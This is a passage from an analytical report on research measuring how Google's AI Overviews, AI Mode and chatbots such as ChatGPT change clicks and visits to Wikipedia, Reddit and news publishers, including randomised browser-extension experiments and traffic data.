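| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −19 | −27% |

Views fell in every edition, and by a larger percentage in Hindi and Indonesian than in English. Across the four comparison languages, the average article lost about 21 views a day, or 13.5%. The main model subtracted those 21 views from the 242 lost in English, which left about 221, or 15% of the English starting level. But the English articles started with nearly ten times as many views. If their views had also fallen by 13.5%, they would have lost 197 a day even if AI Overviews had no effect.

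Comparing percentages instead gives a relative fall of about 3.6%. The researchers' own percentage model, which they ran as a check, gave 3.5%. They had defended subtracting views by arguing that advertising revenue depends on the number of page views. That is a fair reason to report a loss in views, but it doesn't justify attributing to AI Overviews a fall that would have happened anyway. The October version uses percentages throughout.

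The May version also reported that culture articles lost 19.6% and science and technology articles lost 7.4%. The sizes of these losses are unreliable because they come from the same kind of subtraction. The ranking is plausible, since a short summary can answer a question about a celebrity more easily than one about quantum mechanics.

### Other explanations for Wikipedia's loss

Anything else that reduced English search visits in 2024, but not German or French ones, would look like an effect of AI Overviews. The core update that Google began on 5 March 2024 is an obvious candidate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested for an early fall by pretending that AI Overviews had launched in March, using only data from before the real launch. They found no significant change in English visits relative to either language in March and April. A ranking change later in the year could still have contributed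 to the fall.

English visits were gaining on French ones before the launch. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the estimated loss relative to French is 10% to 11%. The same adjustment leaves the estimate relative to German at about 5%.

The researchers also calculated how far the languages would have to drift apart for other reasons before the data could no longer rule out an effect of zero. For German, the result holds if each month's drift after the launch stays below 40% of the largest monthly change before it. For French, the limit is 35%. They consider this robust because it allows the drift to build up over eight months. But the margin is not very wide, since a steady drift in one direction, well below the largest earlier monthly change, could account for the whole fall.

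Wikipedia's public data combines traffic from all outside search engines. Google told the Brazilian technology site UOL Tilt that this makes it impossible to isolate Google's part, according to Search Engine Journal. Yoganarasimhan replied that other search engines supply little of the traffic and that the timing matches Google's launch. This reply is persuasive because, if the other search engines supplied 10% of search visits, they would have had to lose more than half of those visits to cause a 5.45% fall on their own. However, Microsoft's Bing introduced its own AI answers in the summer of 2024, so it could have caused a small part of the loss.

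Chatbots could have drawn readers away as well. A study of browsing records covered by UCLA Anderson Review found that Wikipedia seemed unaffected by chatbots in 2023. By October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was reporting that human page views across all languages had fallen about 8% in a year, and it blamed both generative AI and social media. But Germans and French people use chatbots too, so chatbots could explain the 2024 result only if English-language readers switched to them faster.

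### More comments on Reddit

Reddit is a collection of discussion forums. Google lists its adult forums in ordinary search results but does not cite them in AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 34,329 adult forums as the comparison group for 70,683 others, from January 2024 to July 2025. They treated exposure to AI Overviews as starting on 15 August 2024, when Google expanded the feature beyond the United States.

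| Average comments a day per forum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary forums | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult forums | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, a gain of 12.0% over the ordinary forums' starting level. The number of people commenting rose 12.4% by the same method, so the growth came from more people joining in rather than regulars writing more.

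The choice of method changes the size of the estimated gain in comments but not its direction. About a quarter of that estimate comes from the decline of the adult forums. If that decline had separate causes, the ordinary forums gained at most about 9%. If it reflects a decline that would have affected all of Reddit, a comparison in percentages would put the gain at about 22%.

Adult forums are also an odd comparison for the rest of Reddit. A presidential election and a new administration prompt a lot of political argument, but little of it takes place in adult forums. Comments on the ordinary forums peaked in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. Leaving out that month only lowers the estimate to 11.2%, but political interest lasted much longer than a month. On the other hand, a few big political forums could not have produced the pattern of gains, which were proportionally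 largest in fairly small forums, at 56% for those with roughly 240 to 2,080 subscribers, compared with 10% for the largest.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wikipedia to the kind of content. An AI summary can replace a fact, but someone who wants other people's experience of a knee operation still has a reason to open the Reddit discussion. The researchers used an AI model to sort the forums into those based on opinions and experience, which gained 17.6 comments a day, and those based on facts, which gained 7.7. These are absolute gains, so some of the gap could be due to a difference in typical forum size between the groups. The fact-based forums also gained, which the explanation doesn't predict by itself, so something else about Reddit must matter, perhaps that people can reply.

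Frequent citation can't explain the contrast between Wikipedia and Reddit, because AI summaries cite both often. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit are the sites that AI summaries link to most, and together they made up 15% of the sources listed in the summaries that Pew Research Center examined. But citation could make both sites differ from an ordinary publisher, because links in the summaries may replace some of the clicks they lose further down the page.

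The two studies also measure different things. Only a small minority of visitors write comments, so Reddit could have gained commenters while losing people who just wanted to read an answer.

Reddit's gain faded after August 2025, the month Zhang and colleagues give for the worldwide launch of AI Mode, and by November it was indistinguishable from zero. They argue that conversations with AI Mode began to replace those on Reddit. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because all American users had AI Mode from May 2025 and the gain held steady through July.

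### From Wikipedia to publishers

Overviews can supply many of the facts that Wikipedia offers. A newspaper that mostly covers breaking news, where overviews are rare, should lose less traffic. Publishers of explainers and reference pages are more like Wikipedia, but few are as well known or cited as often. The 5% figure could therefore be too high for some publishers and too low for others.

Wikipedia sells no advertising, so the lost visits cost it no ad revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site of similar size with ads would lose between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year. They assume that each lost visit means only one lost page view and that the effect stays the same all year.

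## Randomised experiments that hide AI Overviews

The Wikipedia estimate assumes parallel trends. An experiment that randomly chooses who sees AI Overviews doesn't need that assumption, because random assignment makes the groups similar from the start. Google can run such an experiment on millions of people, but it has published no click figures from one. In 2026 two academic teams ran their own by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that can change a Google results page as it loads.

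### How Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They wanted people who used their computers for ordinary browsing, not just paid surveys. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history for the previous 20 days had to show at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 days of activity. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 were in the final sample. The researchers excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google as a job, because their searches would not be typical.

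The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people used Google as normal.
- 374 people used Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed that the overviews were missing. In a survey at the end, over 95% of people in each of the first two groups said they had seen no change to Google or weren't sure. This matters because people who knew what the experiment was testing might have changed how they searched.

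The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview, including when the extension then removed it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups using only searches that triggered an overview, which avoids the selection problem in Pew's comparison.

Agarwal and Sen registered their plans the day before recruitment began, so they could not choose their main measures after seeing the results. In the registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they planned for a sample of about 1,500 people. The smaller final sample probably did little harm to the main result, because they had calculated that 125 people per group was enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

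### The effect on clicks

Agarwal and Sen published a first draft in April and revised it in June. Both versions give results for searches that triggered an overview:

| Version | Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of the overview |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June | Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| June | Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |
| April | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
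| April | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | +33% |

The June version covers the same number of people as the April one but, at 68,089, about 2,000 fewer searches. Removing those searches probably caused the small differences between the versions.

Searches that led to at least one click averaged about 1.4 clicks, with or without an overview (0.37 ÷ 0.27 and 0.62 ÷ 0.46). Overviews therefore reduced clicks mainly by making people less likely to visit any website.

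The totals include clicks on the links inside overviews, so the 39.8% already counts the visitors that overviews send to websites. Those links supplied only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen. This was far fewer than the clicks lost elsewhere on the page.

Clicks on ads did not change measurably. In April's figures, both groups averaged about 0.02 ad clicks per search, so few that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

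The experiment clearly shows that overviews reduce clicks, but it is too small to measure the loss as precisely as the figure of 39.8% suggests. April's draft also gives totals for the 713 people in the first two groups who stayed for both weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw the overviews made about 16 organic clicks each, and people who didn't see them made 7.6 more. The margin of error on that difference is about four clicks either way, which puts the loss at roughly 18% to 42%.

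Searches that triggered no overview provide a check on the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, so both groups should have clicked about equally often. In April's figures, the normal group clicked 0.63 times per search and the group without overviews clicked 0.66 times, a difference small enough to be chance. If the second group happened to contain people who click slightly more, adjusting for that would lower April's estimate from 38% to about 35%.

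Agarwal and Sen also swapped the two groups after the first two weeks. People who started seeing overviews again clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, Search Engine Journal reported. This makes it unlikely that a difference between the people in the two groups caused the original result. However, only about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

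Across all searches, including those that triggered no overview, the normal group made 0.52 organic clicks per search in April's figures, and the group with overviews hidden made 0.64. The normal group therefore made about 19% fewer clicks per search, though part of that difference comes from a chance gap between the groups on searches that triggered no overview.

Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches people made, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out the increase of over 10% that Reid reported. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the normal group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. Even if overviews increased searches by 10%, 40% fewer clicks per search would still leave websites with about a third fewer clicks from searches that trigger an overview (1.10 × 0.60 = 0.66).

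### Which searches lost clicks

Most of the loss came from *informational* searches, in which people want to learn something. These made up 71% of all searches, and 53% of them triggered an overview. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search.

Agarwal and Sen found no measurable effect on navigational searches or on *transactional* ones, which people make to buy or do something. But only 12% of searches were transactional, and 6% of those triggered an overview. That left about 500 searches across the two groups, too few to show that overviews are harmless to sites that depend on shoppers.

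The overview's position also seemed to matter. Google put it above all the ordinary results in more than 87% of cases. Hiding an overview there raised clicks by 88%, which means showing it had cut them by about 47%. Hiding one further down the page made no difference to clicks.

These results don't show that moving overviews down the page would restore the lost clicks, because Google chose where the overviews appeared. It may put them lower on searches that people are less likely to abandon after a short answer. In April's figures, searches with a lower overview led to more clicks than searches with one at the top, even when the extension hid both. Agarwal told Seufert that Google could make overviews less prominent or let people choose whether to open them. Testing either idea would require a separate experiment.

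With the overview at the top, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without the overview. The second result got 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. The first result lost the most clicks because it got the most without the overview, but all three lost about half their clicks or slightly more. In Law's analysis of search terms, by contrast, the proportional loss was largest for the top result and smaller for results further down the page.

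Overviews had a larger effect on people over 37 and on people who felt comfortable using AI tools. Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for the older half of participants and 0.18 for the younger half. Agarwal and Sen found no clear differences by gender, race or trust in AI. They tested five characteristics, and the evidence for the differences by age and comfort is fairly weak, so a larger experiment would need to confirm them.

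### The dispute over "bounce clicks"

Google's main defence of overviews is that the clicks they remove were worth little. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* reports that on 23 April 2026 Reid told Bloomberg's podcast *Odd Lots* that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", which are visits by people who open a page, find a fact and quickly return to Google. Reid said that people who want to read at length still click. Reid also told PPC Land that an overview might satisfy someone who only meant to skim a headline, but would not replace a long article for someone ready to spend ten minutes reading it.

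This is a plausible account of how people use search, since someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol has little reason to stay on a chemistry site after finding it. But Reid has made versions of the argument since August 2025 without publishing supporting data.

If Reid is right, hiding overviews should bring back mostly short visits, and the average visit should look worse in the group without overviews. Agarwal and Sen tested this in three ways:

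- **Returns to search.** About 4 in 10 clicks that opened a page in the same tab ended with the person going back to the results, in both groups.
- **Ten-second visits.** About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any further activity on the page, again in both groups.
- **Time on site.** The researchers found no significant difference in how long people stayed.

The ten-second measure shows how far these results are from what Reid's explanation predicts. With overviews, people made 0.37 clicks per search, so about 0.067 per search were ten-second visits. Without overviews they made another 0.25 clicks. The share of ten-second visits in the group without overviews should then have been:

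> if all the extra clicks were ten-second visits = (0.067 + 0.25) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 51%
>
> if half of them were = (0.067 + 0.125) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 31%

The actual share was about 18%. Overviews removed some short visits, but they seem to have removed longer ones in about the same proportion.

Ten seconds is a strict limit, because a reader might take half a minute to find one fact in a long article. The other two measures should catch some of those visits, although time on site is hard to record accurately. The measure of returns to search is close to Google's definition of quality. In August 2025 Reid defined quality clicks as those after which people don't quickly click back, so Google would struggle to argue that Agarwal and Sen tested something irrelevant.

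Sen suggested to Seufert that Google might be measuring something the extension could not record, such as purchases. Google may also be looking at clicks on the links inside overviews, and the experiment had too few of those to judge their quality separately. These explanations could make some of Google's statements true, but they would not show that the lost clicks were mostly bounces, and the experiment is good evidence against that claim.

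Even if Reid were right, publishers would lose page views, because a ten-second visit counts as one. They would also lose some ad views, since a page usually has time to load some ads in ten seconds.

### Whether people missed the overviews

If overviews save people a lot of effort, the better service could justify the lost clicks. At the end of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average scores were about 4 out of 5 on all three questions, with or without overviews.

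Radsch says the results show that overviews "Give Users Nothing", and argues that competition authorities in the European Union, Britain and Brazil now have the evidence they need. In September 2025 an American judge had refused to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products, because he had heard no testimony from publishers about the harm.

The survey doesn't quite support a claim that strong. Participants answered once, after two weeks, about Google as a whole. An overview that saves 20 seconds on a simple question is useful, but few people would remember it by the time they took the survey. Agarwal told Seufert that the survey could have missed small improvements in convenience. Measuring how long people took to find an answer would have been more informative.

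Still, the survey could detect a large change, since scores in the AI Mode group were about a point lower. The similar scores in the other two groups therefore suggest that any benefit from overviews was too small to affect people's general opinion of Google. Agarwal's explanation is that people read whatever is at the top of the page, so they use an overview when Google shows one and are just as content to open a link when it doesn't.

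### The second experiment

In August 2026 Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, published a similar experiment. They enrolled 1,444 people and tracked the searches of 1,100 of them for seven days, according to Search Engine Journal. One group used Google as normal. A second group had an extension that hid AI Overviews and sent AI Mode searches back to ordinary Google. A third group had its searches redirected to AI Mode.

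The extension found overviews by looking for particular pieces of code in the page, and Google changed that code during the experiment. The share of overviews the extension hid fell from 90% on the first day to zero over the course of the week. Overall, it hid 51.1% of them.

Even so, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that removing the AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points. In this experiment, the rate is the share of searches that lead to a visit to an outside website. The extension's failure to remove some overviews can't explain the increase, because those overviews made this group more like the normal one.

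The most comparable figure from Agarwal and Sen is the share of all searches with at least one organic click. In April's draft, this was 40% in the normal group and 50% in the group without overviews, a difference of 10 points. If the 8.8-point difference already corrects for the overviews that the extension failed to hide, the two experiments' results are close. If it is a simple comparison of the groups, hiding every overview might have raised the rate by about 17 points (8.8 ÷ 0.511), much more than Agarwal and Sen found.

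Wang and colleagues also found no detectable change in people's opinion of Google when the extension removed its AI features. This adds little to Agarwal and Sen's survey. The overviews were back by the end of the week, so participants had recently used the feature whose absence the researchers wanted to test.

### What happened in AI Mode

Both teams found that people visited fewer websites when they had to use AI Mode. In Agarwal and Sen's June results, people in AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about 32% fewer than the 0.53 in the normal group. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, even if someone asked several questions, so comparing clicks per question would probably show a larger loss.

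But many people in the AI Mode group dropped out, either by removing the extension or by installing another that forced Google to show a plain list of links. Those who stayed probably liked AI answers more than those who left, and may already have been less inclined to click. That could make the loss look larger than it would be for everyone, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

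The satisfaction results, by contrast, probably understate how unhappy people were with AI Mode, because those who disliked it most had probably already left. People who remained in AI Mode rated Google 1.14 points lower than the normal group did for overall satisfaction, 1.15 lower for the quality of information and 0.87 lower for ease of finding it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence on AI Mode, because its extension redirected 94.7% of searches in the AI Mode group. The click-through rate fell by 18.8 percentage points, and people made fewer visits to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. The drop in Reddit visits fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that AI Mode ended Reddit's gain in comments.

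People assigned to AI Mode also had fewer but longer search sessions, and heavy Google users cut back the most. The share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 percentage points. Publishers could recover some of the lost visits through those search engines, but those gains would have to offset both fewer Google searches and fewer clicks per search.

These results are weaker evidence against Google's claim that people love AI Mode than Search Engine Journal suggested, because the experiment forced participants to use AI Mode for every search. Someone looking for a bank's login page gains little from a conversation with an AI model, and participants complained that particular websites were hard to reach. People who open AI Mode by choice can save it for questions that suit it. For news-related searches, Wang and colleagues also found no clear difference between people's opinions of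 AI Mode and of ordinary search.

The AI Mode results are most useful as a warning about what could happen if Google made AI Mode the standard form of search. They don't measure how many visits publishers lose to AI Mode now, because that depends on how often people choose it and what they would otherwise have searched for.

### How far the results apply

Agarwal and Sen studied paid volunteers, with an average age of about 38, who agreed to let researchers record their browsing. If the larger effect on older participants is real, the average loss could be higher in an older population.

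The extensions worked only on computers. An overview takes up more of a phone's screen, so it might reduce clicks more there. People also search for different things on phones, and these experiments can't show how much that matters.

One or two weeks is a short time to change a habit. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would reduce the loss, or that Google might move search closer to AI Mode, which would increase it. Google has already changed the product since the experiment ended in February 2026, and the option to ask follow-up questions under an overview gives people another reason to stay on Google.

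The 39.8% also covers clicks to every kind of website, including shops, forums and government services. Publishers that depend on informational searches could have lost more than the average, while those whose readers mostly search for them by name could have lost less. Agarwal and Sen have not published a separate estimate for publishers.

Hiding an overview also doesn't recreate Google as it was before May 2024. Back then, Google might have answered some of these searches with a featured snippet. If Google now leaves out the snippet when it shows an overview, hiding the overview leaves a page with neither. Agarwal and Sen's estimate would then be larger than the loss publishers suffered when overviews replaced snippets.

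## Chatbots as a rival to search and as a source of visitors

AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Google, while chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT compete with it. Chatbots could reduce the number of visitors publishers get by answering questions that people would otherwise have typed into a search engine. They also link to websites, so they could still send some of those people to publishers.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied both effects in records of US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, collected by the measurement company Comscore. During that period OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search, which lets the chatbot look things up on the web before it answers. Paying subscribers got it on 31 October 2024, people with free accounts on 16 December, and people without an account on 5 February 2025.

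### How often people leave ChatGPT for a website

Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to an outside website. They counted a visit only if the browser reported that the person had come from ChatGPT or Google. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside website from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

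The two percentages use different units. A query is a single search, while a session is a conversation that can contain many questions. Suppose someone asks five questions about a lawn, then opens one website. On Google, that counts as five queries with one visit, a rate of 20%. On ChatGPT, it counts as one session with a visit, a rate of 100%.

Counting by session makes ChatGPT look like a better source of visitors, so its gap with Google widens when both are measured in the same unit. In July 2025, the only month with good data on individual messages, just 1.3% of messages to ChatGPT were followed by a visit. When the researchers grouped Google queries into sessions, between 55% and 83% of the sessions included a visit, depending on what else the person was browsing.

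People also use ChatGPT for tasks that wouldn't lead them to a website anyway, such as rewriting an email. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 308 Americans for *Beyond Search* and found that people were seeking information in about two thirds of chatbot conversations. Even if the other third could never produce a visit, the rate for the information-seeking conversations would be only about 8% (5.4 ÷ 0.667).

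The same researchers found that people visited an outside website within five minutes of 70% of their chatbot queries, compared with 64% of their searches. These figures don't show that chatbots refer people to websites more often than search does, because they count any visit in that time, whether or not the person followed a link. For example, they would include someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and then checks Facebook.

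Comscore recorded about 31.5 million visits from Google and 168,000 from ChatGPT, a ratio of 187 to one. To make up for a 34% fall in visits from Google, ChatGPT would have had to send about 64 extra visits for each one recorded (187 × 0.34). Some visits from ChatGPT arrive without a referring address, but they could make up the difference only if the records missed nearly all of ChatGPT's visits.

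These totals cover every kind of website, and publishers probably did worse than average. Ad-supported sites' share of visits from ChatGPT was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of visits from Google. The share was 13.1 points larger for reference sites and 8.8 points larger for online tools. Social media's share was 15.7 points smaller, so some of the ad-supported gap probably comes from sites such as Reddit and TikTok rather than publishers.

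### Chartbeat's figures for publishers

Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled across Chartbeat's network between December 2024 and December 2025. In 2026, page views from ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini all fell, according to Search Engine Journal. Over the full two years, page views from AI services grew eightfold.

Chartbeat's published figures for the chatbots' share of traffic range from "under 1%" to 0.01%:

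| Where it appeared | What it counts | Share of | Figure |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Axios, March 2026 | All chatbots | Page views from referrals | Under 1% |
| Chartbeat's own report | All chatbots | All page views | Under 1% |
| PPC Land, January 2026 | ChatGPT only, at over 2,500 sites | Total traffic | 0.02% |
| The 2026 playbook, in Search Engine Journal | AI referrals | Total traffic | 0.01% |

The first two figures are only upper limits, so they don't contradict the others. Axios also calculated shares from a smaller total. Internal traffic, direct traffic and dark social made up 67.6% of page views in July 2026. Excluding them would roughly triple a chatbot's share, raising 0.02% to about 0.06%, which is still far below 1%.

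The difference between 0.02% and 0.01% is odder, because the smaller figure covers more chatbots. The decline in 2026 or a different set of sites could explain it. Rounding may matter too, since 0.0151% rounds to 0.02% and 0.0149% to 0.01%.

Digiday's *From hype to reality* reports that ChatGPT generated 5.3 million page views in April 2025 across more than 3,700 publishers in Chartbeat's network, an average of about 1,400 each. The network averaged roughly 31 billion page views a month that year, so ChatGPT's share was about 0.017%. Reading "under 1%" as "nearly 1%" would therefore overestimate the traffic more than fiftyfold.

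ChatGPT replaced almost none of the traffic publishers lost from Google Search. After a 34% fall, Google Search supplied 5.8% of the network's page views in early 2026, so the loss was equal to about 3% of page views (5.8 ÷ 0.66 − 5.8). ChatGPT supplied 0.02% of page views, about 1/150 of that loss.

Chartbeat may be misclassifying some chatbot visits as dark social. If one in a hundred dark social page views came from a chatbot, the chatbots' share would be above 0.1%, about ten times the playbook's figure. Even then, chatbot traffic would replace only a small part of the lost search traffic.

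Licensing deals with OpenAI don't seem to have brought publishers many readers. From July to November 2024, the company's partner sites gained an average of 18 visitors, according to Digiday. That was twice as many as other sites, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chartbeat also draws a doubtful conclusion about the readers who arrive from AI services. News sites get 4.8 page views per article from these services, while home and garden sites get 10.6, and the company infers that news readers "get their answer and leave". But these figures count only arrivals at each article. Chartbeat credits any further pages readers open to internal traffic, so the figures can't be used to tell whether they stayed. News sites may get fewer views per article because they publish more articles, each of interest for only a day or two.

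### Searching after people take up a chatbot

In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 Americans who adopted ChatGPT or a rival chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They defined adoption as the start of three straight weeks of use, and compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted a chatbot. Most chatbots at the time could not search the web or link to websites.

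Adopters searched more for the first three weeks, then about as much as before. From week 20, their searches averaged 21.7% below the earlier level. The margin of error is wide, with the decline ranging from under 1% to about 43%.

Searches containing a question word fell by a third. Searches for a website by name fell by an estimated 30%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that these searches held steady, which would mean that people still used Google to find sites they knew, but the estimate doesn't establish this.

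The effect on websites depended on their size. Padilla and colleagues divided sites into four groups with equal traffic. The three groups of bigger sites contained only 867 sites in total and showed no clear loss. The fourth group contained about 4.5 million smaller sites, and adopters' page requests to them fell 41.8%. That group includes almost every site on the web, probably including many that Chartbeat classes as large. Adopters' visits to the sites that got the fewest clicks from search fell 20.6%, although chance could explain that drop.

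Shi and colleagues used a similar design to study 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly in 2024 or 2025. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo again rose at first, but by weeks 20 to 30 they were down by 13.8 a week, about 39% below the level before adoption, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 65%.

Searches fell sooner in households that adopted ChatGPT after ChatGPT Search opened to everyone, which suggests that the feature drew searches away. However, Comscore's data covered only 54 of those households through week 19. When the researchers used the same 54 households for every week, the difference between earlier and later adopters shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

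Gholami and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion after studying 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. Searches rose briefly, and the number of different websites people visited each week stayed higher than before. The researchers suggest that chatbots complement search instead of replacing it.

The three studies conflict less about searching than they seem to. Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after they adopted a chatbot, and the large falls in the other two studies came after about 20 weeks. They also measured website visits differently. Someone who used to open five sites four times each, and now opens ten sites once each, visits twice as many sites but half as many pages. Gholami and colleagues' method can also compare people who adopt later with people who have already adopted, which distorts the estimates if a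 chatbot's effect builds up over time. Padilla and colleagues chose a method that avoids this.

A more basic weakness of all three studies is that people choose when to start using a chatbot. A student might start using ChatGPT in the week a big project begins, search heavily on Google for the same project, and search less once it is finished. The student's Google searches would rise and then fall even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them.

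### When ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

On 5 February 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT Search to people without an account, a change whose timing households did not choose. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's chatbot Gemini but not ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, the first group used ChatGPT more, but the researchers detected no overall change in its conventional searches. The estimated change was zero, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way. The median household made 18.5 searches a week, so a fall of around a fifth is still possible.

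This is stronger evidence about cause than the 39% fall, because a change in a household's own circumstances can't have set the date. But these households already had ChatGPT, so the comparison measures only the added effect of the search feature. Any searches they had given up when they first started using the chatbot were already missing from the starting level. Gemini may also have been replacing searches in the comparison group, which would hide a similar loss among the ChatGPT users.

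The average may hide a difference between light and heavy searchers. Households that had searched least before the change cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%, while heavier searchers showed no clear change. Shi and colleagues suggest that light searchers mostly want things a chatbot can supply, such as a calculation or product information, while heavy searchers are more often looking for a video or a discussion on a particular site.

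That explanation is plausible, but the light searchers gained only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches, which is oddly high. They may have used their existing sessions differently, or the data may have missed most of their conversations, since Comscore rarely records conversations for people without an account. If neither is true, something besides ChatGPT reduced their searches. The researchers also chose how to divide the households after comparing alternatives, and they call the results exploratory.

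The study has no usable estimate for news publishers. Visits from search engines to news sites fell by about 33% after the change according to one statistical method, and rose by less than 1% according to another. The two groups' visits to news sites had also been following different trends before February.

### How many searches Google could have lost

Even if the 39% fall was entirely ChatGPT's doing, it applied only to regular users. In Comscore's data, ChatGPT never reached more than about 7.9% of active households in a month, while Google reached about 49%. Suppose that every ChatGPT household also used Google, searched as often as other Google households, and cut its searches by 39%:

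> ChatGPT users as a share of Google households = 7.9 ÷ 49 ≈ 16%
>
> fall in all Google searches = 0.16 × 0.39 ≈ 6%

The true figure for that period could be lower, because many of those households used ChatGPT only occasionally. It could also be higher if ChatGPT users search more than other people. The data also leaves out phones.

ChatGPT has also grown since July 2025. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 claim that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, not counting questions it answers without searching the web. People may ask ChatGPT things they would never have typed into Google, so this doesn't mean Google lost a fifth of its searches.

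Each search that moves from Google to ChatGPT lowers publishers' chance of getting a visit. About 31 of every 100 Google queries led to a visit, compared with about one of every 100 messages to ChatGPT. Messages that trigger a web search probably lead to visits more often than that average. But even at five times the rate, moving 100 searches from Google to ChatGPT would cut visits from about 31 to 6 or 7. The loss would be smaller if people mainly moved searches that seldom led to a click.

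## How much of the 34% fall AI Overviews can explain

Agarwal and Sen's experiment supplies both numbers needed to estimate how many clicks AI Overviews cost websites across all searches. In early 2026, overviews appeared on about 41% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by about 40%:

> loss across all searches = 0.41 × 0.40 ≈ 16%

This assumes that if Google showed no overviews, the searches that now have them would lead to as many clicks as the searches that don't. The difference would be small, and accounting for it lowers the result by less than one percentage point.

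To cause a 34% fall alone, AI Overviews would have had to go from appearing on no searches to appearing on 85% of them (0.34 ÷ 0.40), about twice the rate in the experiment.

### Growth during 2025

Overviews had already been running in the United States for seven months in December 2024, when Chartbeat's year begins. Any clicks lost before then were missing from the starting level, so only the growth of overviews during the year can explain the year's fall:

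> clicks remaining = (1 − 0.40 × later rate) ÷ (1 − 0.40 × earlier rate)

Suppose AI Overviews cut clicks by 40% on the searches where they appeared, and their share of searches rose from 20% to 41%. Total clicks would have fallen from 92% to 83.6% of what they would have been without overviews, a drop of about 9% (0.836 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.91).

There is no good measurement of how often AI Overviews appeared in ordinary searches in December 2024. The closest is the 18% that Chapekis and colleagues found for March 2025. Growth in two sets of tracked searches gives another way to estimate the rate. Semrush, which sells data to search marketers, found overviews on 6.5% of its search terms in January 2025 and 15.7% in November. Aral and colleagues found them on 42% of their US queries in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Scaling 41% back by the same proportions gives starting rates of about 17% and 26%.

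The table applies the formula to several starting rates. Informational searches trigger overviews more often, so they have their own rows, with starting rates raised in the same proportion.

| Searches | Earlier rate | Later rate | Fall in clicks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0% | 41% | 16% |
| All | 20% | 41% | 9% |
| All | 30% | 41% | 5% |
| Informational | 0% | 53% | 21% |
| Informational | 26% | 53% | 12% |
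| Informational | 39% | 53% | 7% |

The rates that Aral and colleagues measured imply a fall of 12%, and Semrush's imply 4%. All of these results are well below 34%. If overviews had started on 20% of searches, they would have had to reach 98% to cause the whole fall. If they had started on 30%, even showing one on every search would not have been enough.

The rows that start at 0% describe places where Google launched overviews during 2025, including much of the European Union. In most of these countries, overviews appeared on 55% to 70% of the queries that Aral and colleagues ran, much like in the United States. By this arithmetic, Europe should have lost more search traffic than the United States. But in the year to November 2025, Chartbeat's European sites lost 17% and its American sites lost 38%, so much of the American loss probably had another cause.

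### Why the effect could be larger

Publishers that depend on explainers and recipes face AI Overviews far more often than the average website. People Inc. says AI Overviews appear on 90% of the searches associated with its content. At that rate, they would cut its search clicks by 36% compared with having none.

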